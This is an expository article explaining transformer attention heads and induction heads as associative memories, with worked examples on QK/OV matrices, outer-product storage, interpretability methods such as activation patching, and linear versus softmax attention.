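# Transformer attention as associative memory, and the induction head as a pattern for routing information

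## What an attention head does with its inputs

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in nearly all current large language models. It takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, computes a score for every possible next token. Attention is the part of the network that moves information from one position to another, and an attention head is a single unit of attention.

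An associative memory returns a stored value when given its key. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes et al., 2023) treats the weight matrices of attention heads as memories of this kind, each storing pairs of vectors. The best-understood case of such memories working together is the induction head, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes in very small models. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a text has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley", the head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs".

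Much of the interest in induction heads comes from their possible role in in-context learning, which means improving at a task from the prompt alone, without changing the model's weights. The term goes back to a 2020 paper by Brown and colleagues on inferring a new task from examples or instructions. Some later work, including *Nested Learning* (2025), applies it to any adaptation to a given context. How models do this is still largely unknown, according to *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025).

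### From a token to next-token scores

The width of the model, $d$, is the number of entries in its internal vectors, which ranges from hundreds in a small model up to tens of thousands in a large one. The embedding matrix $W_E$ has one column of length $d$ for every token in the vocabulary. The model starts by looking up the column for each token in the text.

From then on it only adds. Each layer reads the current vectors, computes something from them and adds the result back in. Elhage and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write out the sum, which for one position after $\ell$ layers is

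$$x^{(\ell)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{i=1}^{\ell} \left( \text{Attn}_i + \text{MLP}_i \right)$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the embedding, $\text{Attn}_i$ is what the attention heads of layer $i$ add, and $\text{MLP}_i$ is what that layer's multilayer perceptron adds. The multilayer perceptron is a small nonlinear network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the vector into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of all the exponentials.

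A model with no layers would compute only $W_U W_E$ applied to the current token. At best, it could learn which token tends to follow another, such as "Obama" after "Barack". To predict better than this, a model needs information from other positions, which only attention provides.

Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer subtracts it. Layers can use different directions in the stream for different purposes, but the number of dimensions is limited. Elhage and colleagues point out that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to 1.

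Real models differ slightly from this picture. They normalise the stream before each layer reads it, which rescales the vector by a number that depends on its contents; the rest of the operation can be folded into the neighbouring matrices. *GHC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the single sum the backbone of modern language models, but also points to several new models that keep parallel streams. In these, each layer reads a learned mixture of the streams and adds a scaled copy of its output to each.

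### One head, step by step

All vectors are columns. Let $q$ be the position where the head writes its output, and let $k$ range over the positions it can read from, which in a language model are $q$ and all earlier positions. The head has four trained matrices. $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ each map a vector of length $d$ to a much shorter one of length $d_{\text{head}}$, often 64 or 128, and $W_O$ maps back to length $d$.

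1. The head computes a query vector $W_Q x_q$ at position $q$ and a key vector $W_K x_k$ at every position $k$.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. This is the attention score.
3. A softmax over the scores gives the attention weights $A_{qk}$, which are positive and sum to one.
4. It computes a value vector $W_V x_k$ at every position and averages the values using those weights.
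5. It multiplies the average by $W_O$ and adds the result to the residual stream at $q$.

The four matrices only ever act in pairs, so two products describe the whole head:

$$\text{score}(q,k) = x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k, \qquad W_{QK} = \frac{W_Q^\top W_K}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

$$\text{output}(q) = \sum_k A_{qk}\, W_{OV}\, x_k, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

The QK matrix determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix determines what it moves from there. A position with the vector $x$ contributes $W_{OV}x$, scaled by its attention weight. Both matrices are $d \times d$, but their rank is at most $d_{\text{head}}$, because the query, key and value vectors have only $d_{\text{head}}$ dimensions. Most of the models that Elhage and colleagues studied have 12 heads of 64 dimensions each, so these matrices are $768 \times 768$ with rank at most 64. They are used only for analysis, because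 running a model with them would waste a great deal of computation.

Notation varies between papers. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) writes the score as $x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s$ and calls the query position the "destination" and the key position the "source". Bietti and colleagues fix the query matrix to the identity in their simplified model, so $W_K$ takes the place of $W_{QK}$.

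Nothing so far depends on word order. Bietti and colleagues add a position vector to each token's embedding, so $x$ includes the token's position. Many models instead use rotary embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the score depends on the distance between the two. Rotary embeddings do not rotate the values, and *RoVE* (2026) describes the OV side of these models as blind to position, meaning that a token contributes the same vector, apart from its attention weight, whether it is three places back or three hundred. Strictly speaking, a rotary head has a different QK matrix for each distance, but Franco and colleagues rotate the token vectors beforehand so that they can use one matrix per head.

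### Where to attend and what to move

A toy case with $d = 2$ shows how far apart the two choices are. Suppose the text is "the cat sat", the head is writing at "sat", and its matrices are

$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This QK matrix gives a high score when the first entry of the query vector $x_q$ and the second entry of the key-side vector $x_k$ are both large. The OV matrix swaps the two entries of its input.

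| Token | Vector x | Score from "sat" | Attention weight | Vector moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 1) |
| cat | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| sat | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 0.24 | (0.5, 1) |

The head's output is the weighted sum of the last column, about (0.79, 0.33). The weights depend on $W_{QK}$ but not on $W_{OV}$, and the reverse is true of the last column.

If the vector for "cat" is doubled to (0, 2) and the attention weights stay fixed at the values in the table, the contribution from "cat" doubles and the output becomes (1.45, 0.33). With fixed weights, the head is a linear function of its inputs, so scaling an input scales its contribution by the same factor, and adding two inputs adds their contributions. If the weights are instead recomputed, the score for "cat" rises from 2 to 4, its weight rises to 0.94, and the output is (1.90, 0.06). The head is nonlinear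 only because its attention weights depend on the inputs, first through a score that multiplies two input vectors together and then through the softmax.

Elhage and colleagues extend this to whole models by imagining running a model once to record every attention weight, then running it again with those weights fixed. In an attention-only model, ignoring normalisation, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the tokens. This linearity does not extend to the multilayer perceptrons, which contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

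This split causes errors in trained models. In a one-layer model, a head that raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at" must also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in". This happens because its QK matrix links "keep" to "in" and "at", its OV matrix links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", and no matrix takes all three words at once. Elhage and colleagues report that such errors are very common in the one-layer models they examined.

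### Heads add up, and later heads read the sum

Textbook descriptions of attention stack the averaged values of all the heads in a layer into one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix. Cut that matrix into blocks, one per head, and the product becomes a sum:

$$\left[ W_O^1 \;\; W_O^2 \;\; \cdots \right] \begin{pmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \\ \vdots \end{pmatrix} = \sum_h W_O^h\, r^h$$

where $r^h$ is the average of head $h$'s values. The stacked form is faster on hardware, but the two are equal. Heads in the same layer all read the same stream, each computes its own attention weights, and none of them has access to what the others produce. An analyst can therefore study one head at a time and add up the effects. Two heads can still do the same job, so a head with no apparent role may simply be one whose work another head covers.

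Heads in different layers do interact, through the stream. Suppose head 1 sits in the first layer and head 2 in the second. By the time head 2 computes its keys, the vector at position $k$ is no longer only $x_k$; it also contains $\sum_j A^1_{kj} W^1_{OV} x_j$, information that head 1 fetched from other positions. Putting that into head 2's score, and keeping only the token's own vector on the query side, gives

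$$x_q^\top W^2_{QK}\, x_k \;+\; \sum_j A^1_{kj}\; x_q^\top W^2_{QK} W^1_{OV}\, x_j$$

The second term lets head 2 attend to position $k$ because of a token at another position. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, and the induction head depends on it. In Q-composition, head 1's output changes the query instead of the key. In V-composition, it changes the value, so head 2 passes on information that head 1 has already moved. The pair then acts like one extra head with the OV matrix $W^2_{OV} W^1_{OV}$.

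Any two heads in different layers can compose, but they do so only if the later head's matrices respond to the directions in which the earlier head writes. Elhage and colleagues measured composition by the size of the product, such as $W^2_{QK} W^1_{OV}$, relative to the sizes of its two factors. Their first plot for a two-layer model showed almost no composition except K-composition with a single first-layer head. That plot came from faulty code, and the corrected version shows more composition but still includes the K-composition with that head.

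More recent work traces the same links in trained language models on single prompts. The score before the softmax is an exact sum of contributions, one for each earlier component and each direction of the QK matrix. Franco and colleagues rank these contributions by their effect on an attention weight, then remove them in that order, largest first, until the weight falls below a threshold. They ran this on three standard tasks in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, all small by current standards. Most of the signals they found each lay along a single direction of the head's QK matrix, which suggests that heads respond to quite narrow parts of the residual stream. The method explains why a head attends where it does, but not whether that attention matters for the model's answer. On one of the tasks, they also removed some of these signals and often saw a measurable effect on performance.

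### Ablation and activation patching

Ablating a component means replacing its output with zeros or an average and measuring how much worse the model does. If performance drops, something downstream depended on that output.

Activation patching replaces one of a model's internal vectors with the one the model computed on a different text. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the experimenter saves a vector from a run on "The Louvre is in", inserts it into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and checks how far the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris".

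The choice of replacement matters. Zero has no special meaning for most internal vectors, and zeroing one can push the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. Using an average over many texts disturbs the model less, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that this removes only the information that varies across those texts. A large enough change may also do damage wherever it is made, so *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision model, compares each intervention with an arbitrary one of the same size at the same place.

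The direction of patching also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize": a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the two together. Patching vectors from a run on random words into the correct run breaks the behaviour at both the head and the neuron, so both are necessary. Patching correct vectors into the random-word run restores the behaviour only at the neuron, because the head's output is not enough without "Peace". An experimenter who ran only the second test would miss the head. Path patching can test whether the neuron receives the head's output directly, because it changes the input to a single later component and leaves the others unchanged.

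Ablation can also understate what a head does, because some models have backup heads that do little until another head is ablated and then take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so ablation would show less than a third of the original head's contribution.

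## A weight matrix as a store of paired vectors

A single entry in a head's trained QK or OV matrix means little by itself. Bietti and colleagues interpret these matrices by their effect on vectors that already have a meaning, such as one token's embedding and another's unembedding vector (the row of $W_U$ that produces that token's logit).

The building block is the outer product. For two column vectors $u$ and $v$ of length $d$, the outer product $v u^\top$ is a $d \times d$ matrix whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is $v_a u_b$. Multiplying it by a vector $x$ gives $v\,(u^\top x)$, which is $v$ scaled by the dot product of $u$ and $x$. A weight memory is a weighted sum of such products:

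$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^\top$$

The vectors $u_i$ are the keys, the vectors $v_j$ are the values, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between them. (Some papers swap the letters.) Suppose the keys all have length one and are orthogonal, so that the dot product of any two is zero. Then $W u_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$, because every other key contributes nothing. If the values meet the same condition, a second dot product picks out one strength:

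$$v_j^\top W u_i = \alpha_{ij}$$

When the vectors are only nearly orthogonal, the equality becomes an approximation.

Transformers compute numbers of this form. For a QK matrix, $u_i$ is the vector at the attended position, $v_j$ is the vector at the position the head writes to, and the result is an attention score. For an OV matrix, $u_i$ is the vector the head reads, $v_j$ is an unembedding vector, and the result is a contribution to a logit.

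### Two countries and their capitals

Take $d = 2$, with France $= (1, 0)$ and Japan $= (0, 1)$ as keys and Paris $= (0.6, 0.8)$ and Tokyo $= (-0.8, 0.6)$ as values. All four have length one, and each pair is orthogonal. Storing France→Paris and Japan→Tokyo with strength one gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -0.8 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

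Multiplying $W$ by France returns $(0.6, 0.8)$, which is Paris exactly. Paris scores 1 and Tokyo scores 0.

Now tilt Japan's key towards France's, to $(0.2, 0.98)$, so that the two have a cosine of 0.2, and build the matrix again by the same recipe. The France key now also sets off part of the Japan entry:

$$W u_{\text{France}} = v_{\text{Paris}} + 0.2\, v_{\text{Tokyo}}$$

The second term is cross-talk. Paris still scores 1 and Tokyo only 0.2, so recall succeeds if the network takes the highest score. A softmax over these two scores would give Paris a probability of only 69%. Multiplying the matrix by 10 raises that to 99.97%, although the proportion of Tokyo in the answer stays the same.

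Overlap between the values narrows the gap further. If Paris and Tokyo had a cosine of 0.3, the scores would be 1.06 and 0.5. Unequal strengths are a more serious problem because they can make the wrong value score highest. If training had reinforced Japan→Tokyo to a strength of 6, the France key would return Paris plus 1.2 Tokyo, and Tokyo would outscore Paris even with the orthogonal values of the first example.

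This cross-talk comes from the recipe as well as from the keys. Kohonen and Matti Ruohonen (1973) showed that a matrix exists that recalls every pair perfectly as long as the keys are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. In the example, replacing the stored France key with $(1, -0.204)$ and the stored Japan key with $(0, 1.02)$ removes the cross-talk, because each new key has a dot product of one with its own country's vector and zero with the other's. The method works for at most $d$ keys, because no more than $d$ vectors of length $d$ can be linearly independent. With more keys, the best available matrix only minimises the squared error.

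A language model does not need perfect recall, because the right token only has to score highest and the output need not equal a particular vector. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines success this way, which lets a matrix store far more than $d$ pairs. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) finds that under the plain sum, the correct scores vary widely from pair to pair, so some fall below a competitor while others exceed every competitor by more than necessary. The best matrix lifts each correct score just above the strongest competitor, and it can hold several times as many pairs as the plain sum.

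### Why long random vectors barely overlap

A cosine of 0.2 is large for two random vectors in a model of realistic width. Bietti and colleagues draw each embedding entry from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $1/d$. The squared length of such a vector is a sum of $d$ terms that average $1/d$, so it is close to one. The dot product of two different vectors is also a sum of $d$ terms, but each term is a product of two independent entries, with mean zero and variance $1/d^2$. These variances add up to $1/d$, so the dot product typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{d}$.

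The typical overlap between two random unit vectors is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.2 for $d = 25$, 0.09 for the $d = 128$ that Bietti and colleagues use in most of their experiments, and 0.04 for $d = 768$. Only $d$ vectors can be exactly orthogonal, but many more can be nearly orthogonal. In 768 dimensions, the largest overlap between one random vector and 50,000 others is about 0.17. The small errors from these overlaps add up as a matrix stores more pairs, which limits how many it can hold.

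Random matrices give a model an easy way to make new labels. If $W_0$ is a $d \times d$ matrix with random entries of variance $1/d$, then $W_0 u$ has length close to one and is nearly orthogonal to $u$ and to every other embedding. A model can therefore carry "France, the token here" and "France, the token one place back" in the same residual stream as two vectors that hardly interfere. Bietti and colleagues call the second vector a remapped embedding, and their induction circuit relies on it.

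It is less certain how much of this carries over to trained models. Bietti and colleagues assume that $d$ is large enough rather than bounding the errors. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, go further and set every overlap to exactly zero in their definition. Trained embeddings are not random. Words with similar uses, such as the names of two countries, tend to get similar vectors, even though their associations are the ones a model most needs to keep separate.

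Giorlandino and colleagues offer a partial answer for embeddings that are still independent Gaussian draws but are more likely to point in some directions than others. A change of coordinates turns this case into the one where all directions are equally likely. The matrix can be adjusted to compensate for the change, so the best matrix holds as many pairs as before. The argument requires the embeddings to spread at least a little over all $d$ dimensions. It does not cover embeddings that form tight clusters by meaning, and it concerns the best matrix, which training may not find.

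### Correlation memories in 1972

Memories of this kind are much older than transformers. Karl Steinbuch's Learning Matrix, from the early 1960s, stored outer products and required orthogonal keys to avoid cross-talk. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) describes it as one of the earliest models of associative memory. Holograms also inspired work at the time, because a hologram spreads each item over the whole store and so survives damage to any one part.

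Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, replaced Steinbuch's matrix with $M = c \sum_p x^{(p)} q^{(p)\top}$, where $q^{(p)}$ is a key, $x^{(p)}$ is the data stored with it and $c$ is a constant. Kohonen allowed keys to overlap and measured the resulting cross-talk by the size of the overlap. To classify a pattern, the model again chose the class with the largest output. The memory also tolerated missing memory elements. In a simulation, Kohonen stored two 140-element patterns in 4,000 randomly placed memory elements, instead of the 19,600 in a complete matrix. Keys that resembled a stored pattern retrieved most of it.

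Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, derived the same matrix from a model of neurons. One group of neurons projects to another, and each connection changes in proportion to the product of the activity at its two ends. Over many pairs of activity patterns, the total change is a sum of outer products, one for each pair. Presenting the first pattern of a pair then produces the second, plus noise from the other pairs.

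Anderson also calculated that, for recognising a stored pattern, the ratio of squared signal to average squared noise is $MN/K$, where $N$ is the number of neurons in each group, $M$ is the number of connections per neuron and $K$ is the number of other stored pairs. With full connections and $N = d$, this is $d^2/K$. Barnfield and colleagues' estimate for a modern linear memory is consistent with this. With $n$ stored pairs and a correct score of about 1, a competing score has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{n}/d$.

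These memories are linear, so a blend of two keys returns a blend of two values, and repeating the lookup does not select one of them. In a transformer, the softmax makes that selection, either over positions or over the vocabulary.

### How gradient descent writes the pairs

Kohonen built the matrix by formula, but a language model's matrix comes from gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that most reduces the prediction error. Bietti and colleagues prove that in a simple setting, gradient descent also produces a sum of outer products.

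Suppose the model sees one token $z$ and must predict the next token $y$. The embedding $w_E(z)$ and the unembedding vectors $w_U(k)$ stay fixed, and only the matrix $W$ between them learns. The logit of token $k$ is $w_U(k)^\top W w_E(z)$, a softmax turns the logits into predicted probabilities $\hat{p}(k \mid z)$, and the loss is $-\log \hat{p}(y \mid z)$. The gradient follows from the chain rule:

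1. Raising the logit of token $k$ changes the loss at a rate of $\hat{p}(k \mid z)$, minus one if $k$ is the correct token.
2. That logit changes with the entries of $W$ at rates given by the outer product $w_U(k)\, w_E(z)^\top$.
3. Multiplying the two, summing over $k$ and averaging over the data gives

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_k \mathbb{E}_z\!\left[ \big( \hat{p}(k \mid z) - p(k \mid z) \big)\, w_U(k)\, w_E(z)^\top \right]$$

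where $p(k \mid z)$ is the true frequency of $k$ after $z$. Descent subtracts this gradient. It therefore strengthens the link from $z$ to every token that the model underrates and weakens the link to every token that it overrates.

With three possible answers (Paris, Tokyo and Rome) and $W = 0$, the model gives each a probability of one third. A single step of size one on the example France→Paris adds

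$$\left( \tfrac{2}{3} v_{\text{Paris}} - \tfrac{1}{3} v_{\text{Tokyo}} - \tfrac{1}{3} v_{\text{Rome}} \right) u_{\text{France}}^\top$$

If the vectors are orthogonal, the probability of Paris after France is now 58%. The next step on the same example adds only 0.42 times the vector for Paris, because the error has shrunk.

Since every step adds terms of the same kind, the trained matrix must have the form

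$$\hat{W} = \sum_{z,k} \alpha_{zk}\, w_U(k)\, w_E(z)^\top + c\,W_0$$

where $\alpha_{zk}$ is the strength of the link from $z$ to $k$, $W_0$ is the random starting matrix and $c$ is a scaling factor. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, changes the coefficients but not the form. The starting matrix matters little to recall in a wide model, because testing it against any one pair gives a number of about $1/\sqrt{d}$.

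The loss is convex in $W$, so every local minimum is a global one. With enough steps of a suitable size, gradient descent should therefore bring the predicted probabilities close to the true ones. If the embeddings are orthogonal, setting $\alpha_{zk} = \log p(k \mid z)$ makes the two equal. The trained matrix is closer to a table of log frequencies than to a list of facts, because it has a coefficient for every pair of tokens, including rare ones.

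The proof depends on its simple setting. If the embeddings are also trained, the outer products added early in training use older versions of the keys, which may no longer match the current ones. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, only reweights past gradients, so the update is still a sum of these outer products. Adam, a common optimiser, rescales each entry of the matrix separately, so the update is no longer such a sum. In a real model, the input to the matrix is also rarely the embedding of a single token.

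### Sums of embeddings, and pairs that need their own answer

Because the residual stream is a running sum, a matrix that reads it acts on each term separately:

$$W(u_1 + u_2 + u_3) = W u_1 + W u_2 + W u_3$$

A matrix that stores paired vectors can ignore irrelevant parts of its input without a separate step to remove them. If $W$ has entries for token embeddings and none for position vectors, then the token "France" at position 40 returns the vector for Paris plus a small error from the chance overlap between the position vector and the stored keys. Bietti and colleagues show that training with gradient descent can produce this filtering.

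The same property rules out other tasks. Bietti and colleagues point out that $W$ must map $u_i + u_j$ to $W u_i + W u_j$, so it cannot map the pair to a new vector chosen for that pair. How much this limits the network depends on the task, because the network may only need to give the right answer the highest score.

Suppose the input is a country plus a relation. Let France return Paris + euro, Japan return Tokyo + yen, "capital" return Paris + Tokyo, and "currency" return euro + yen. Then France plus "capital" gives 2 Paris + euro + Tokyo, so Paris has the largest coefficient. The other three combinations work the same way. A linear memory can answer some questions that seem to need both words at once, because only the right answer is returned by both words.

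It fails when the effect of one word reverses with the other. "Very good" and "not bad" should count as positive, and "not good" and "very bad" as negative. Let $m(\cdot)$ be the amount by which a word raises the positive score above the negative one. The four phrases require

$$m(\text{very}) + m(\text{good}) > 0, \qquad m(\text{not}) + m(\text{bad}) > 0$$

$$m(\text{not}) + m(\text{good}) < 0, \qquad m(\text{very}) + m(\text{bad}) < 0$$

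The two sums in the first line add up to the same total as the two in the second line, and that total would have to be both positive and negative. No $W$ avoids this contradiction, however large $d$ is.

A nonlinear step can detect when two embeddings are present together. Suppose a neuron computes $(u_i + u_j)^\top x - 1$ and replaces negative results with zero. If the embeddings are orthogonal, its output is 1 when both are present and 0 when only one is. The neuron can then write a separate vector for the pair. Bietti and colleagues therefore suggest multilayer perceptrons as the place for such associations.

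The limit applies to vectors summed into a single input. A QK matrix takes two inputs, one from each position, so it can store a separate entry for a particular pair. But it returns only a score, so the OV matrix still has to supply the content.

### When the description is empty

Any matrix is a sum of outer products, so writing one in that form proves nothing about what it stores. The first France and Japan matrix above shows how little. It is a rotation, and for any two orthogonal unit vectors $a$ and $b$,

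$$W = (Wa)\,a^\top + (Wb)\,b^\top$$

The matrix "stores" $(0.6, 0.8) \to (-0.28, 0.96)$ as exactly as it stores France→Paris. Its four numbers don't distinguish the two countries from any other input. The countries matter only because the rest of the network produces the vector $(1, 0)$ when the text contains "France" and decodes $(0.6, 0.8)$ as "Paris".

Training does not remove the difficulty. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, write any linear layer trained by gradient descent as

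$$W = W_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\, x_t^\top$$

where $x_t$ is the layer's input on training example $t$ and $e_t$ is the error signal it received, scaled by the learning rate. For a new input $x$, the layer returns $W_0 x$ plus all the old error signals, each weighted by the overlap $x_t^\top x$. An input orthogonal to every training input gets nothing from training at all. Irie and colleagues call their proofs trivial and trace the result to work on the perceptron, an early neural network, from 1964. They also note that the decomposition is not unique.

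The result holds for both image classifiers and language models. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) restates it in a review of memory research, and *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) applies it to almost any deep learning system. *Nested Learning* extends the description to the optimiser, treating momentum as a second memory that stores gradients. Because the description applies so widely, it cannot by itself explain what is special about an attention head.

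Bietti and colleagues' Lemma 1, on gradient descent, is more specific than Irie and colleagues' formula. The sum in the formula has one term for every training input, and its keys are whatever vectors the layer received. In the lemma, the keys and values are the embeddings of known tokens.

The form $W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij} v_j u_i^\top$ can represent every matrix only if the vocabulary is large enough. The main experiments of Bietti and colleagues use 65 tokens and 128 dimensions, so token pairs supply 4,225 coefficients for a matrix of 16,384 numbers, and most matrices of that size do not fit the form. With 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions, there are 2.5 billion coefficients for about 590,000 numbers. If the embeddings span all the dimensions, every matrix then fits in infinitely many ways, so the weights do not determine the strengths $\alpha_{ij}$. Any test has to use the scores $v_j^\top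 W u_i$, which are still well defined.

Describing a trained matrix as a memory is a testable claim only if the analyst names the keys, the values and the intended pairs before looking at the scores. The claim then predicts that the intended pairs will score well above the others, by a margin that a random matrix of the same size would not produce. It also predicts that the model uses the stored pairs, so the named keys should reach the matrix during normal operation, and removing one pair's outer product should damage that association much more than the rest. If the analyst chooses the vectors to fit the matrix, or if the scores look like those of a random matrix, the description only rewrites the matrix in different notation.

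Bietti and colleagues test the first prediction with what they call a memory recall probe. They write down the pairs that a matrix should contain, feed in each key, and count how often the intended value scores highest among all the candidates:

$$R = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|} \sum_{(i,j) \in \mathcal{M}} \mathbb{1}\!\left\{ \arg\max_{j'} v_{j'}^\top \hat{W} u_i = j \right\}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of intended pairs, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is one when the statement in braces is true and zero otherwise. With 65 candidate tokens, a random matrix would score about 1.5%, so a value near 100% is strong evidence that the matrix stores the pairs. The probe does not measure the margin by which the correct value scores highest, and it cannot detect other functions of the same matrix.

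Most of the theory based on this reading concerns models where such a test is easy to set up. Wang and Sato list six earlier works that treat weight matrices as associative memories. Five analyse linear models or transformers with one or two layers. The sixth, on editing facts stored in GPT, studies a full language model but offers no theoretical analysis.

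## Associations held in the prompt instead of the weights

Suppose a user writes that Ana's door code is 417 and asks for the code later in the same prompt. No trained matrix contains that pair, so the model has to find the code in the prompt. People use the phrase "attention as associative memory" for both this kind of lookup and the trained matrices of the previous section, and their algebra is nearly identical.

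A memory stored in the weights stays the same for every text once training ends. A prompt memory consists of the key and value vectors that a head computes from the current text and looks up with a query. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the name of a new person in the text, which only the prompt can supply, with the name of a celebrity, which training can store. In practice, a model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache, which *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the model's key-value memory, and discards them when it has finished.

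### Attention without the softmax

Number the positions in the text 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let $q_s$, $k_s$ and $v_s$ be a head's query, key and value vectors at position $s$. Without the softmax, each value's weight is simply the dot product of its key with the query, so the result at position $t$ is

$$\sum_{s \le t} v_s \,(k_s^\top q_t) = \Big( \sum_{s \le t} v_s k_s^\top \Big) q_t = S_t\, q_t, \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$$

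In linear attention, the matrix $S_t$ is a sum of outer products, like Kohonen's, but each new token adds a key-value pair to it while the trained weights stay fixed.

*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) shows that linear attention is formally equivalent, apart from normalisation, to a design from the early 1990s. In that design, a "slow" network with ordinary trained weights writes the "fast" weights of a second network as it reads its input. In linear attention, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are the slow weights, and $S_t$ holds the fast ones. Training determines how the model computes its keys and values, whereas Kohonen's were given in advance.

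The matrix $S_t$ stays the same size however long the text is. With keys and values of 128 entries, it has 16,384 numbers. A softmax head has to keep every key and value, which takes 256 numbers per token, so it needs more storage once the text is longer than 64 tokens.

The fixed size causes cross-talk between stored pairs. Schlag and colleagues trained small models to read a list of random key-value pairs and then return the value for one key. With 64-dimensional keys, plain linear attention began to make errors at about 60 pairs. Variants that first expanded each key to 128, 256 or 384 features began to fail at about as many pairs as they had features. Softmax attention did best and had trouble only with more than 500 pairs.

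Extra features remove only part of the cross-talk. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory*, study a memory that uses $R$ random features to approximate a similarity $K_{ij}$ between keys $i$ and $j$. For $N$ stored pairs with random values, the cosine between the recalled value and the correct one is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\,1 + (N-1)/R + \textstyle\sum_{j \ne i} K_{ij}^2\,}}$$

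The middle term under the root shrinks as features are added, but the last term does not. If ten other keys each have a similarity of 0.5 to the key being looked up, the cosine cannot exceed about 0.53, no matter how many features the memory has.

A plain sum also has no way to replace a pair. If the text changes Ana's code from 417 to 902, the same key returns both values added together. Schlag and colleagues instead use a "delta rule", which reads out the value $\bar{v}_t$ currently stored under the key and writes only the correction:

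$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - \bar{v}_t)\,k_t^\top$$

where the model computes $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, from the current token. In a test that reassigned keys to new values, the plain sum failed and the delta rule did better than all the other variants. On Wikipedia articles, the delta rule lowered the perplexity of a small linear model from 38.3 to 35.5, against 34.1 for a standard transformer. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.

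The gap in recall is still large in newer models. *Triadic Linear Attention* (Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues, 2026) compared a transformer of about 400 million parameters with Gated DeltaNet, a linear model that combines the delta rule with gradual forgetting. The two predicted the text of long books about equally well. On six tasks that depend on recalling details from the text, the transformer averaged 41.6% and Gated DeltaNet 26.2%. A version with a second key for each value and four times the storage reached 31.1%.

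### How the softmax sharpens recall

If three stored pairs score 2, 0 and 0 against the query, the softmax exponentiates the scores to 7.39, 1 and 1, so the matching pair gets $7.39/9.39$, or 79% of the weight. If the scores are 6, 0 and 0, it gets $403.4/405.4$, or 99.5%, and the output is almost exactly that pair's value.

In this example, linear attention would return exactly the right value, because the other two scores are zero. The softmax helps when keys overlap. With scores of 2, 1 and 1, linear attention gives the right value half the total weight, and tripling every score leaves that share unchanged. The softmax gives it 58%, and tripling the scores raises this to 91%. A head with softmax can therefore sharpen its recall by making its queries or keys longer, which linear attention cannot do.

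Zhong and colleagues estimate the size of this effect for random keys, assuming the query exactly matches one of them. For linear attention, the ratio of squared noise to squared signal is about $N/d_{\text{head}}$, which is 16 for 1,000 pairs and 64 dimensions. With exponentiated scores, the ratio falls to about 0.0008. That figure depends on long keys, which put the correct score at about 8 and most of the others within a few units of zero.

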